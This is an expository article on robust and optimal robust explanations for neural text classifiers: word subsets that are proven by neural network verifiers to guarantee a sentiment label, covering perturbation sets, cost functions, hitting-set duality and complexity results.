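# Robust covering explanations for classifiers: input subsets that guarantee a prediction

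## Explaining one prediction of a text classifier

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A person can learn very little from these numbers about why a particular review was classified as negative. One way to answer that question is with a robust explanation, which is a set of words from the review that guarantees the label. As long as those words stay the same, no change to the other words, within stated limits, can alter the label. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, computed such explanations for small networks that classify the sentiment of reviews and tweets (NLP stands for natural language processing). Falconmore, a member of the same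 team, extended the idea to networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers in a doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (2022).

### From words to a label

One film review in these experiments reads, "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected." Most people would take that as faint praise, but a network that La Malfa and colleagues trained, with an accuracy of 0.82, labelled it negative. Another of their networks, with a different design and an accuracy of 0.89, classified it correctly.

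Neither network works on letters. A lookup table called a word embedding first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its vector. La Malfa and colleagues used five numbers per word, which is very few, because short vectors kept the later proofs manageable and still gave acceptable accuracy on a task as simple as sentiment. Falconmore gives three examples, shown here with their straight-line distances from "good":

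| Word | Vector | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.477, 0.541, 0.469, 0.522, 0.584 | 0 |
| excellent | 0.413, 0.580, 0.421, 0.558, 0.543 | 0.103 |
| car | 0.510, 0.469, 0.549, 0.479, 0.499 | 0.148 |

These embedding values start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Because the network was trained on sentiment labels, words that point towards the same label tend to end up close together, and closeness reflects sentiment more than dictionary meaning. The differences in distance can also be modest. "Car" is less than 1.5 times as far from "good" as "excellent" is, so a loose threshold for which words count as near "good" would include "car" as well.

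The network that misjudged the review takes 25 words as input and represents each as five numbers, so the nine-word review is padded and becomes 25 × 5 = 125 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the results and adds a constant. In the most common design, the unit then replaces a negative result with zero (a unit of this kind is called a ReLU). The last layer produces one score per label, here a for negative and b for positive. A final step called softmax turns the scores into numbers that sum to one, and the value for negative is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Softmax never changes which score is larger, so the network labels the review negative exactly when a is greater than b. Proving that a label cannot change therefore means proving an inequality between the two scores.

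### Scoring words and selecting words

A global explanation describes what a classifier does across all its inputs, perhaps as a list of rules or a table of the words it associates with each label. A local explanation concerns one input and the label it received. A global explanation is of limited use for understanding the review above, because "dreadful" may be associated with negative reviews in general without having determined the label in this case. Falconmore gives a similar example from Twitter, in which a simple network labelled a tweet positive although the user was complaining that they wanted to listen to Taylor Swift and could not find the CD. Whether the singer's name alone was enough to produce that label is a question about one tweet, and it matters because a label that rests on a name is a sign of bias.

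Many local methods, such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, give every word a number meant to express its contribution to the prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that such methods assume the network behaves almost linearly near the input. That assumption may not hold for the review about the dreadful film. Suppose a network treats "not" alone as slightly negative, "dreadful" alone as very negative, and the two together as positive. Two negative contributions cannot add up to a positive one, so separate scores for the two words cannot explain the combined effect.

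Other methods select a subset of the words. Anchors, for instance, searches for words that, when kept, preserve the label with high estimated probability. Such a subset implies a falsifiable claim, that the label will stay the same as long as these words do. A list of scores doesn't show how many of the top words one must keep to preserve the label. A subset is therefore a more natural form for a guarantee, provided there is a way to check the claim.

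### Why trying many changes is not enough

The obvious check is to change the other words and see whether the label changes, but neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to change the label. They are best known from images, where a small, calculated change to the pixels can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The usual method is to compute, for each input number, whether a small increase or decrease would do more to weaken the classifier's support for the current label, and then to change all the numbers at once in those directions. The same calculation works on the numbers in a word's vector.

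A network is locally robust at an input if every point in some stated region around that input receives the same label. For text, the region might contain, for each word, every vector within a certain distance of the word's own vector. Most of those vectors don't represent any word, so a proof of robustness over the region is stronger than necessary, and a failure inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. But listing actual sentences instead quickly becomes impractical, because ten candidates for each of nine words already make a billion combinations.

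Sampling from the region can easily miss a failure. If the label changes in one millionth of the region, 10,000 random samples have about a 99% chance of all landing elsewhere. The share can be much smaller than that. The nine words of the review have 45 coordinates in total. If the label flips only when every coordinate lies in the upper half of its range, it flips in 1/2^45 of the region, or roughly one part in 35 trillion. No realistic amount of random sampling would find this failure, although a search that follows the network's gradients might lead directly to it.

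An annual contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks provides some recent evidence of how well such directed searches work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that begins with a standard gradient-guided search. On one set of 60 test problems, some with failures hidden on purpose, that search found no failures, while the strongest entrant found 45. These problems were artificial and designed to be hard to search, however. On a set of 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers, the same search found all 662 failures that the best tools found. Directed search seems to be often very good at finding failures, but it cannot show that none remain.

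### What a verifier does

A verifier can show this. It takes a network, a description of the allowed inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. For the review, the forbidden outputs would be those in which the positive score is at least as high as the negative one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the statement to prove as Φ(x) lies outside S for every x in X, where Φ is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and S is the set of forbidden outputs. The verifier either confirms the statement or returns a counterexample, which is an allowed input that produces a forbidden output.

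A program can prove that a prediction holds for infinitely many inputs by calculating with ranges of values. Bassan and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy network with three inputs, two classes and no negative weights. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so the label is class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first varies between 0 and 1, a hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 has a value between 0×2 + 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 and 1×2 + 1×2 + 1×1 = 5. Carrying ranges like this one through to the output gives class 1 a score between 15 and 22, and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. The lowest possible score for class 2 is higher than the highest possible score for class 1, which proves that the label is class 2 for every value of the first input in that range.

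With negative weights, range arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide. For example, if two hidden units both equal the first input and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. But subtracting a range of 0 to 1 from a range of 0 to 1 gives −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers until the ranges for the two labels overlap, even though no allowed input changes the label. A verifier that relies only on these ranges must then answer "unknown" and is called incomplete, but any statement it does confirm is still true.

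A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time and memory. This is possible because a ReLU unit has only two states: it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. The verifier splits the problem into cases by unit state, or divides the input region into smaller pieces, until it can resolve each part. The number of cases can double with every undecided unit. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit and sometimes reach it before finishing.

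Of the 1,080 statements about sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, 418 were true. The two best tools, which both split into cases, proved all 418 with a limit of 20 seconds per statement. SuperSimple, which tries only bounds after its search fails, proved 161 and left the other 257 undecided.

The experiments on film reviews and tweets used two older verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, a procedure for deciding questions about ReLU networks exactly. Neurify works with approximations that it tightens as needed. It bounds each unit with linear formulas in the inputs, which preserve some of the information that plain ranges lose, and passes the result to a linear solver. A counterexample from the solver may result from the approximation, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*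 (2018), so Neurify tests it on the real network. If the counterexample is spurious, Neurify tightens the bounds on the units it had overestimated and tries again.

La Malfa and colleagues found Marabou fast on fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. It needed a lot of memory on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at each position in the text. Neurify handled convolutional networks better but accepted only inputs laid out as square grids, which is awkward for text. Falconmore credits Neurify with making explanations possible for networks ten times larger than Marabou could handle. The networks in the 2021 experiments were still small, with no more than about 20,000 parameters each.

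Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It settled all 18 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the design of the network and the extent of the allowed changes matter at least as much. For language models, the proofs cover parts of the computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The competition's sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each, and their inputs are sentences that a much bigger language model has already turned into vectors. The proofs don't cover that bigger model.

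A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

For the review about the dreadful film, a verifier can check whether the label always stays the same when all nine words are free to vary. It may well find a counterexample. If all nine words are fixed at their original values, the input cannot change, so the label stays the same. There are 510 other ways to divide the words into fixed and free, and the verifier can in principle check each one to find which words, if kept, guarantee the label.

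## When a subset of words guarantees the label

Before a verifier can check any of these divisions into fixed and free words, someone has to decide how far the free words may move. La Malfa and colleagues give every word w a perturbation set, written B(w), which contains all the vectors that may stand in for w's own vector. Let t be the text, x the list of its word vectors and M the network, so that M(x) is the label. If E is the set of fixed words, then B_E(t) is the set of all inputs in which each word in E keeps its original vector and each other word takes some vector from its own perturbation set. E is a robust explanation exactly when

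M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t).

This means the label stays the same however the free words change within their perturbation sets, even if they all change at once. The guarantee has to cover simultaneous changes because two changes that each leave the label unchanged can flip it together. A "word" here means a position in the text, so a review that contains "the" three times has three separate features, and an explanation may fix one and leave the other two free.

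The definition applies whether or not the label is correct. For example, the network that wrongly labelled the review about the dreadful film as negative still has robust explanations for that label.

### Larger and smaller sets

Every input has at least one robust explanation, the whole input, because fixing every word leaves nothing free to change. This explanation is useless, since it shows only that the same text gets the same label.

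If E is a robust explanation, then any E′ that contains E and further words is also robust. This property is called monotonicity. Any input that is possible with E′ fixed is also possible with E fixed, because a free word can keep its original vector, provided its perturbation set includes that vector. So B_E′(t) is a subset of B_E(t), and a label that is constant over B_E(t) is also constant over B_E′(t).

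Likewise, if a set isn't robust, none of its subsets is robust either. This saves a lot of checking. The nine-word review has 512 possible sets of fixed words, including the empty set and the full one. If a verifier fixes every word except "dreadful" and finds a counterexample, none of the 256 sets that omit "dreadful" can be robust, so one check rules out half of the possible sets. A successful check also settles many sets at once. If fixing "not" and "dreadful" guarantees the label, so does fixing any of the 128 sets that contain both.

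The empty set, the smallest possible set, is robust exactly when the network is locally robust at this text, meaning that no allowed combination of word changes alters the label. In that case, every set of words is a robust explanation by monotonicity, so the definition no longer separates important words from unimportant ones. The network may still use the words, since the allowed changes may be too small to affect the label. Larger perturbation sets might produce a nonempty explanation.

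### A four-word example

For example, a linear classifier labels the text "a charming funny film" as positive. Its margin, the positive score minus the negative score, is 2.9, and the label stays positive while the margin is above zero. Changing a word within its perturbation set can lower the margin by at most 2.5 for "charming", 2.0 for "funny", 1.0 for "film" and 0.5 for "a".

In a linear classifier, each word contributes to the margin independently of the other words. The most that several free words can lower the margin is therefore the sum of the most that each can lower it alone. A set of fixed words is robust exactly when this sum, taken over all the free words, is less than the original margin of 2.9.

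| Fixed words | Free words | Largest total drop | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, charming, funny, film | 6.0 | no |
| charming | a, funny, film | 3.5 | no |
| charming, a | funny, film | 3.0 | no |
| funny, film | a, charming | 3.0 | no |
| charming, film | a, funny | 2.5 | yes |
| charming, funny | a, film | 1.5 | yes |
| a, funny, film | charming | 2.5 | yes |
| a, charming, funny, film | none | 0 | yes |

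If "charming" and "film" are fixed, the margin can't fall below 0.4, so the label can't change. If "charming" and "a" are fixed instead, the margin can fall to −0.1 and the label can change. No single word is enough to guarantee the label, since even with "charming" fixed, changing the other three words can lower the margin by 3.5.

Changing "charming" can lower the score more than changing any other word, yet fixing "a", "funny" and "film" guarantees the label without it. No word is in every robust explanation, because changing any one word lowers the score by at most 2.5, which is too little to change the label. A robust explanation can therefore leave out a word that the classifier uses, as long as the fixed words outweigh the most that word and the other free words can together lower the score.

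Three of the robust sets are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any one word makes them no longer robust: {"charming", "film"}, {"charming", "funny"}, and {"a", "funny", "film"}. Because of monotonicity, removing the words one at a time is enough to confirm this. The third set is longer than the other two, so a subset-minimal set need not be the shortest or minimize the cost function.

If smaller perturbation sets cut every drop to 40% of these values, the total would be 2.4, and the empty set would be robust.

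This shortcut isn't available for a neural network. How much one free word can weaken the prediction depends on the values of the other free words, so adding up separate worst cases may give the wrong answer. Each row of the table would need its own call to a verifier.

### How far a free word may move

The four drops depend entirely on the choice of perturbation sets. One of the two kinds La Malfa and colleagues use is the epsilon-ball around a word, which contains every vector within distance epsilon of the word's own vector. The epsilon-ball comes from computer vision, where a small change to an input number makes a pixel slightly lighter or darker.

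Its contents depend on how one measures distance. One common measure is the largest change in any single coordinate. By that measure, in the small table of vectors given earlier, "good" is 0.064 from "excellent" and 0.085 from "car". An epsilon of 0.07 would let "good" become "excellent" but not "car", while an epsilon of 0.1 would allow both. It is hard to guess from epsilon alone which replacements are allowed.

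The k-nearest-neighbour box starts from actual words. It takes the k words closest to the original and forms the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all their vectors. In other words, the box records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among those words, and the free word may take any value between them. A box around just "good" and "excellent" would let the first coordinate range from 0.413 to 0.477, the second from 0.541 to 0.580, and so on. "Car" falls outside it, because its first coordinate is 0.510. (The original word should count as its own nearest neighbour, so that the box contains its vector and monotonicity holds.)

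La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments. They found k easier to interpret and tune than epsilon, and the verifiers ran faster. A box is also convenient for a verifier because it is a separate range for each input number. A tighter shape around the same k vectors would exclude more of the space between them, but the proofs would require more computation.

Most of the vectors in either kind of set don't correspond to any word. The box around "good" and "excellent" has 32 corners, and only two are the vectors for those words. The other 30 mix coordinates from both, and the interior contains infinitely many more mixtures.

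If a set of fixed words guarantees the label when the free words vary within boxes, it also guarantees the label when the free words are replaced by any combination of their k neighbours. With k = 10 and four free words, that covers 10,000 texts. A set that fails with boxes may still guarantee the label when the replacements are limited to real words.

In the four-word example, fixing "funny" and "film" does not guarantee the label over the boxes, because changes to "charming" and "a" can together lower the margin by 3.0. Suppose the full drop of 2.5 for "charming" occurs only at a corner of its box that is not a word, and the worst real neighbour lowers the margin by 2.2. Real replacements could then lower the margin by at most 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.7, and fixing "funny" and "film" would be enough. Explanations computed with boxes can therefore be longer than word replacement requires. The shortest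 explanation computed with boxes is never shorter than the shortest one that holds for the k neighbours alone.

When only a few words are free, one can settle a doubtful case by trying every combination of actual words. Two free words with ten candidates each give only 100 texts to classify.

### From every possible value to nearby values

The idea of a guaranteeing subset predates its use on text, and originally the features outside the subset could take any value. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called such subsets prime-implicant explanations, after the Boolean logic term for a minimal combination of values that forces a formula to be true.

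One example is a classifier that decides on university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. It admits an applicant if the estimated probability is at least 0.50. For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades together are a sufficient explanation, because the probability stays above the threshold for all four combinations of the other two features (0.91, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00). Neither feature is enough without the other. An applicant with only work experience has a probability of 0.04, as does one with only good grades. The same decision has two more sufficient explanations, each with three features.

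Shih and colleagues obtained these explanations by converting the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one feature at a time. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided this conversion in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They write the model as logical or arithmetic constraints, treat the feature values as hypotheses, and use a solver to check whether some of the hypotheses, together with the constraints, imply the prediction. The results are called abductive explanations because abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, treats the prime-implicant and abductive views as equivalent, but prefers the abductive view because it extends more easily to models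 whose features are not yes-or-no.

Sometimes a very small subset of the input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the rest takes. In one example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two integers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), the output is 1, and the first number alone guarantees it. As long as that number is 3, the second can be any integer. The second number alone also guarantees the output.

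More often, a requirement this strong makes explanations long. Shih and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 yes-or-no votes. Its decisions have 506 prime-implicant explanations in total, and each uses at least 9 votes.

The coordinates of a word vector can be any real number, so without a limit on how far they can move, an explanation usually has to contain the whole text. In a linear classifier, a free word can overcome any margin if at least one of its coordinates has a non-zero weight, since that coordinate can move as far as necessary. "A" can lower the margin by only 0.5 within its perturbation set, but could lower it by 500 without a limit. Every word that has any influence must then be fixed. ReLU networks have much the same problem. Along any straight line, such a network eventually becomes linear, so if moving a word in some direction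 keeps lowering the score for the current label relative to another, the label will eventually change.

La Malfa and colleagues therefore limit how the free words can change. If the limits are too loose, the explanation can still grow to include every word. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest robust explanation was already the entire review at an epsilon of 0.1. That is a large change on the scale of the vectors for "good" and "car", though the network behind this result may have used a different embedding. Larger values of k can also lengthen explanations.

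Bounded explanations are still technically abductive explanations. La Malfa and colleagues show this by changing the statement that the fixed words must imply from "the network outputs the current label" to "if every word lies in its perturbation set, the network outputs the current label". The new statement is automatically true outside the perturbation sets, so only the inputs inside them matter. The existing methods for finding abductive explanations can then be used with little change.

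Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, gave bounded explanations a general definition and named them distance-restricted explanations. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses essentially the same definition. It differs slightly from La Malfa and colleagues' version for text, because it limits the distance between the whole changed input and the original, while theirs limits the change to each word separately. The two versions agree if distance means the largest change in any coordinate. If it means the sum of all the changes, a larger change to one free feature leaves less room to change the others.

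Their running example shows how such a limit on the total change can reduce how many inputs must be fixed. A classifier takes three real numbers and outputs class 1 if the first is strictly between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. Otherwise it outputs class 0. The input (1, 1, 1) is in class 1. Without a limit, all three numbers must be fixed, because a large enough change to any one of them changes the class. With a total change of at most 1, fixing the first number is enough, because four times that number is 4 and the sum of the other two can rise only from 2 to 3.

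The same arithmetic gives the answer for every other limit:

| Limit on total change | Features that must be fixed |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | the first |
| above 2 | all three |

The explanation goes from empty to complete within a fairly narrow range, and it never contains exactly two features. Readers learn very little from "the first feature guarantees the class" unless they also know the limit.

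The limit also trades global validity for a local guarantee, as Marques-Silva describes it. The admissions explanation is a rule about all applicants, under which anyone with work experience and good grades is admitted. A distance-restricted explanation applies only near the original input. If "charming" and "film" guarantee a positive label for "a charming funny film", that guarantee doesn't extend to a different review with the same two words unless its other words lie within the same perturbation sets.

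### Whether nearby vectors preserve meaning

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, who both worked on the 2021 explanations, soon criticised the notion of robustness those explanations use. In *The King is Naked* (2021), they argue that robustness in the embedding space came from image recognition and captures very little of what matters in language.

They object partly because a patch of meaningless vectors can block a proof that would hold for every real replacement. They also think replacing words one at a time is too narrow. If a network is robust around "the movie was good", we may be able to conclude that "the film was nice" gets the same label. But we can't conclude anything about "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses a similar opinion with a different number of words in a different order.

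Many embeddings place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can also be close together. A network that keeps its label when "good" becomes "bad" is robust in the technical sense but misclassifies the review.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether training for robustness helps a network with harder language. They compared groups of 20 small networks on sentences built from templates, with and without training that makes the label resist small changes to the vectors. For fully connected networks, accuracy on sentences with mixed sentiment fell from 47% to 28% with the stronger of two robustness settings, while accuracy on simple negation went from 40% to 42%. Convolutional networks improved on negation, from 38% to 47%. Guessing would give 50% on negation, so neither design learned to understand it through robustness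 training.

However, this experiment has limited bearing on explanations. The stronger setting allowed changes of 0.01 per coordinate in an embedding about 3.17 across, and regions that small probably contain no other words. The results also concern accuracy, whereas a robust explanation describes what the network does, whether or not its prediction is correct.

Opposites in the perturbation set also affect explanations differently. If the set for "good" contains "bad", a network that relies on "good" will change its label when that word is free to vary, so the explanation will have to include "good", as it should. A set that contains only near-synonyms may be worse, because the label may then survive every allowed change to "good", and the explanation can omit the word that made the review positive. This is a real possibility for La Malfa and colleagues, whose embeddings were trained on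 sentiment labels and tend to group positive words together.

The best reply to the objection is that the definition of a robust explanation works with any perturbation set. La Malfa and colleagues note that one can draw a box around any set of words, not just the nearest neighbours. A person could choose acceptable replacements for each word, including opposites to find out which words carry the sentiment. The box would still contain vectors that are not words, but its corners would no longer depend on which words happen to be close in the embedding. Marques-Silva mentions a related remedy for abductive explanations in general, which is to infer constraints that describe realistic inputs and require the guarantee to hold only for inputs that satisfy them. For text, these might exclude combinations of words that never occur together.

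*NLP Verification* (2024) starts from whole sentences. The method changes a sentence at the level of characters, words or the entire sentence, converts the variants into vectors, and encloses them in a geometric shape for a verifier to check. This allows a proof to cover some paraphrases. The method aims to narrow what the paper calls the embedding gap, roughly the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent.

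Better perturbation sets can make the replacements for each free word more sensible, but they do not fully solve the problem for explanations made of words. A robust explanation holds certain words in position while the others change, so its guarantee still covers only texts that keep the original layout of words. A paraphrase may not keep that layout. For example, no position in "an enjoyable thriller" corresponds to "good" in "the movie was good".

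## The cheapest guaranteeing subset

A text usually has many robust explanations. To choose among them, La Malfa and colleagues give each word w a positive cost C(w) and add up the costs of the fixed words. An optimal robust explanation, or ORE, is a robust explanation with the lowest total. In symbols, it is a set E that solves

minimise Σ C(w) over the words w in E, subject to E being robust.

A solution always exists, because fixing the whole text is robust and there are only finitely many sets to compare. If every word has cost 1, the total cost is the number of fixed words, so an ORE is a robust explanation with as few words as possible.

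Shorter explanations are easier to read and give a stronger guarantee because they cover more texts. If each free word has ten allowed replacements, an explanation that fixes two words of a four-word text covers 100 texts, while one that fixes three covers ten.

### Minimal and minimum

In the example "a charming funny film", if every word costs 1, {"charming", "funny"} and {"charming", "film"} are both OREs, so there can be more than one optimum. The subset {"a", "funny", "film"} is also subset-minimal, but it is not an ORE because it costs 3 instead of 2.

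Every ORE is subset-minimal. Suppose an ORE E contains a smaller robust set E′. E has at least one word that E′ lacks, and that word has a positive cost, so E′ has a lower total cost than E. But an ORE has the lowest cost of any robust set, so E′ cannot exist. The proof requires positive costs. If "a" had zero cost, {"a", "charming", "funny"} would tie with {"charming", "funny"} and count as optimal despite the superfluous word.

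A subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if its first input is 1, or if its second and third inputs are both 1. When all three inputs are 1, fixing the first is enough to guarantee the output. Fixing the second and third is also enough, but fixing only one of them is not. If the second condition required 99 inputs to be 1 instead of two, one subset-minimal explanation would have a single input and the other would have 99.

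Unequal costs can make a longer explanation optimal. If "charming" costs 3 and the other words cost 1 each, both pairs cost 4 and {"a", "funny", "film"} is optimal with a total cost of 3. Any subset-minimal explanation becomes the only optimum if the words outside it have high enough costs. The optimal explanation therefore depends partly on the preferences of whoever sets the costs.

### Costs that discourage padding

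The padding tokens that fill out a short review are also features, so with equal costs an explanation can consist entirely of padding. This happened with a review in Falconmore's thesis that reads "... spellbinding fun and deliciously exploitative", followed by four padding tokens. Thirteen pairs of positions each guaranteed the label with an epsilon of 0.05, and two of those pairs contained only padding. That may be useful to know about the network, but it is a poor explanation for someone who wants to know which words mattered.

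Falconmore tried three alternatives to equal costs:

- The simple cost puts a prohibitive price on padding, stand-alone punctuation and words missing from the embedding. Every other word costs 1.
- The probabilistic cost of a word is 1/p, where p is the probability that the network gives a text containing that word the same label as the current text. A word costs 1 if it occurs only in texts with that label, and 2 if half the texts containing it have that label.
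- The hybrid cost combines the prohibitive price for padding and unknown words with the probabilistic cost for the rest.

The prohibitive price should be finite but larger than the cost of all the ordinary words together. The optimum then contains as few penalised tokens as possible and, among the sets that achieve this, as few ordinary words as possible. With a truly infinite price, all explanations that need some padding would tie. (A similar penalty can keep protected words, such as names, out of an explanation whenever a robust alternative exists.)

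For the "spellbinding" review, the simple cost gives ten OREs, one for each way of choosing three of the five ordinary words. Removing padding and punctuation has made the explanations longer, and no ordinary word stands out.

A penalty cannot remove padding that is necessary for the guarantee. For "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre", also followed by four padding tokens, equal costs give five OREs of six positions each, all including padding. Falconmore lists the optimum under the simple cost as the six words without padding. This is probably a mistake, because if those six words were a robust set, they would also have appeared among the OREs for equal costs. The reported total is 106, so the explanation seems to also fix one padding token, at a penalty of 100.

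The probabilistic cost works as intended on "it is a satisfying summer blockbuster and worth a look". With equal costs, fixing any one position except "worth" guarantees the label, so even "it" is enough. The probabilistic cost narrows these nine choices to "satisfying", "summer", "blockbuster" and "look".

The result for the "spellbinding" review is less convincing. The probabilistic cost leaves six of the ten explanations, and all six contain "and", which hardly signals an opinion. Their reported total of 2.92 is impossible under the stated formula, since 1/p is never less than 1, so the total for three words must be at least 3. The program may have used a slightly different formula.

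On average, the more elaborate cost functions left fewer OREs per text:

| Cost function | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32.67 | 29.34 | 12.82 |
| Simple | 22.44 | 17.26 | 10.19 |
| Probabilistic | 16.56 | 6.95 | 5.30 |
| Hybrid | 9.78 | 4.17 | 3.64 |

Falconmore considers fewer explanations an advantage, because a person has less to read. But the sets that a cost function rules out may still guarantee the label. Someone who saw only one of the six explanations for the "spellbinding" review would not learn that any three of the five words would be enough. The ORE collection, which contains all the OREs of one text for one network, shows which words are interchangeable in this way, unless the cost function has already broken the ties between them.

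Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, using a majority-vote classifier, that the number of tied explanations can grow exponentially with the length of the text. If all 25 votes are yes, any 13 of them guarantee the result, so there are 5,200,300 shortest explanations. The "spellbinding" review is a smaller case of the same pattern, since any three of its five words form a majority.

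### Minimum satisfying assignments

La Malfa and colleagues show that an ORE is also a kind of minimum satisfying assignment, a concept from automated reasoning. A satisfying assignment gives values to some of a logical formula's variables so that the formula is true whatever values the others take. A minimum satisfying assignment is one with the lowest total cost.

The formula that connects OREs with abductive explanations is "if every word lies in its perturbation set, the network outputs the current label". To fix a word is to assign it its original vector. If the formula is then true for all values of the unassigned words, the fixed words are a robust explanation.

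The equivalence holds only if the assignment can use only the original values. Otherwise, a solver could assign one word a vector outside its perturbation set, which would make the "if" part false and the whole formula automatically true. The optimal assignment would then set a single word to a value it does not have in the text.

One can also search for the free words instead of the fixed ones. The total cost of the text is constant, so fixing the lowest-cost set that guarantees the prediction leaves free the highest-cost set that can vary without changing it. This free set is called a maximum universal subset. For "a charming funny film", it is {"a", "funny"} or {"a", "film"}. One of La Malfa and colleagues' two algorithms searches for this set.

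### Explanations and counterexamples

Each counterexample changes certain words. If an explanation fixes none of those words, the counterexample is still possible, so a robust explanation must fix at least one changed word from each counterexample.

This condition is also sufficient. If a set of fixed words isn't robust, some counterexample changes only words outside the set. So a set is robust exactly when it shares at least one word with every group of words that can flip the label. Such a set is called a hitting set. The subset-minimal explanations are the hitting sets that stop being hitting sets if any word is removed, and an ORE is a hitting set of lowest cost.

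In the four-word example, changes to a group of words can flip the label if they can lower the margin by at least 2.9. No single word is enough, but four pairs are:

| Words changed | Largest total drop |
|---|---|
| charming, funny | 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 |
| charming, film | 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5 |
| charming, a | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 |
| funny, film | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |

Every larger group that can flip the label contains one of these pairs, so an explanation only has to hit all four. Fixing "charming" hits the first three, and fixing either "funny" or "film" hits the last. Without "charming", an explanation must include "funny", "film" and "a" to hit the first three pairs, and it then hits the fourth as well. This gives the three subset-minimal explanations found earlier.

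Conversely, the smallest groups of positions that can flip the label are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. In the review "it is a satisfying summer blockbuster and worth a look", each of nine positions is an explanation on its own. Any counterexample must therefore change all nine, which is not obvious from the list of explanations alone.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove this two-way relation for distance-restricted explanations and trace it to earlier work on diagnosing faults. They also give an example of how explanations can change when the distance limit grows. In a version of it, a classifier takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 everywhere except at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), if each number may change by at most 0.5, the only counterexample is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both numbers, so fixing either one guarantees the output. If each may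 change by up to 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also counterexamples. Each changes just one number, so an explanation must fix both.

A larger limit never removes a counterexample, so the cost of the cheapest explanation can only rise or stay the same. But the number of explanations can fall, as it does here from two to one.

### How hard the search is

Finding a subset-minimal explanation is the easier task. A program can start with every word fixed and free the words one at a time, fixing a word again if the verifier finds a counterexample. By monotonicity, a word that had to stay fixed must also stay fixed once more words are free, so the program checks each word only once, which takes 25 checks for a text of 25 words.

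The result depends on the order in which the program tries the words. For "a charming funny film", going from left to right, it frees "a" and "funny" and leaves {"charming", "film"}, which is optimal. If it starts with "charming", it frees only that word and leaves {"a", "funny", "film"}.

This method works only if the guarantee is absolute. Consider a classifier with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs "no" only when the first is yes and the second is no. An applicant with yes for both gets "yes". If nothing is fixed and all combinations are equally likely, the output stays the same with probability 0.75. Fixing the first input lowers this to 0.5, so adding a feature makes the explanation worse. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that if a probability threshold replaces the guarantee, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal explanation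 for every decision tree, unless P = NP.

Finding a minimum explanation is harder even with an absolute guarantee. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified the problem's complexity for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs, where the free features may take any value. The table's last column is for deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists. The middle column follows from the procedure above.

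| Model | Check one set | Find a subset-minimal set | Find a minimum set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | one such check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

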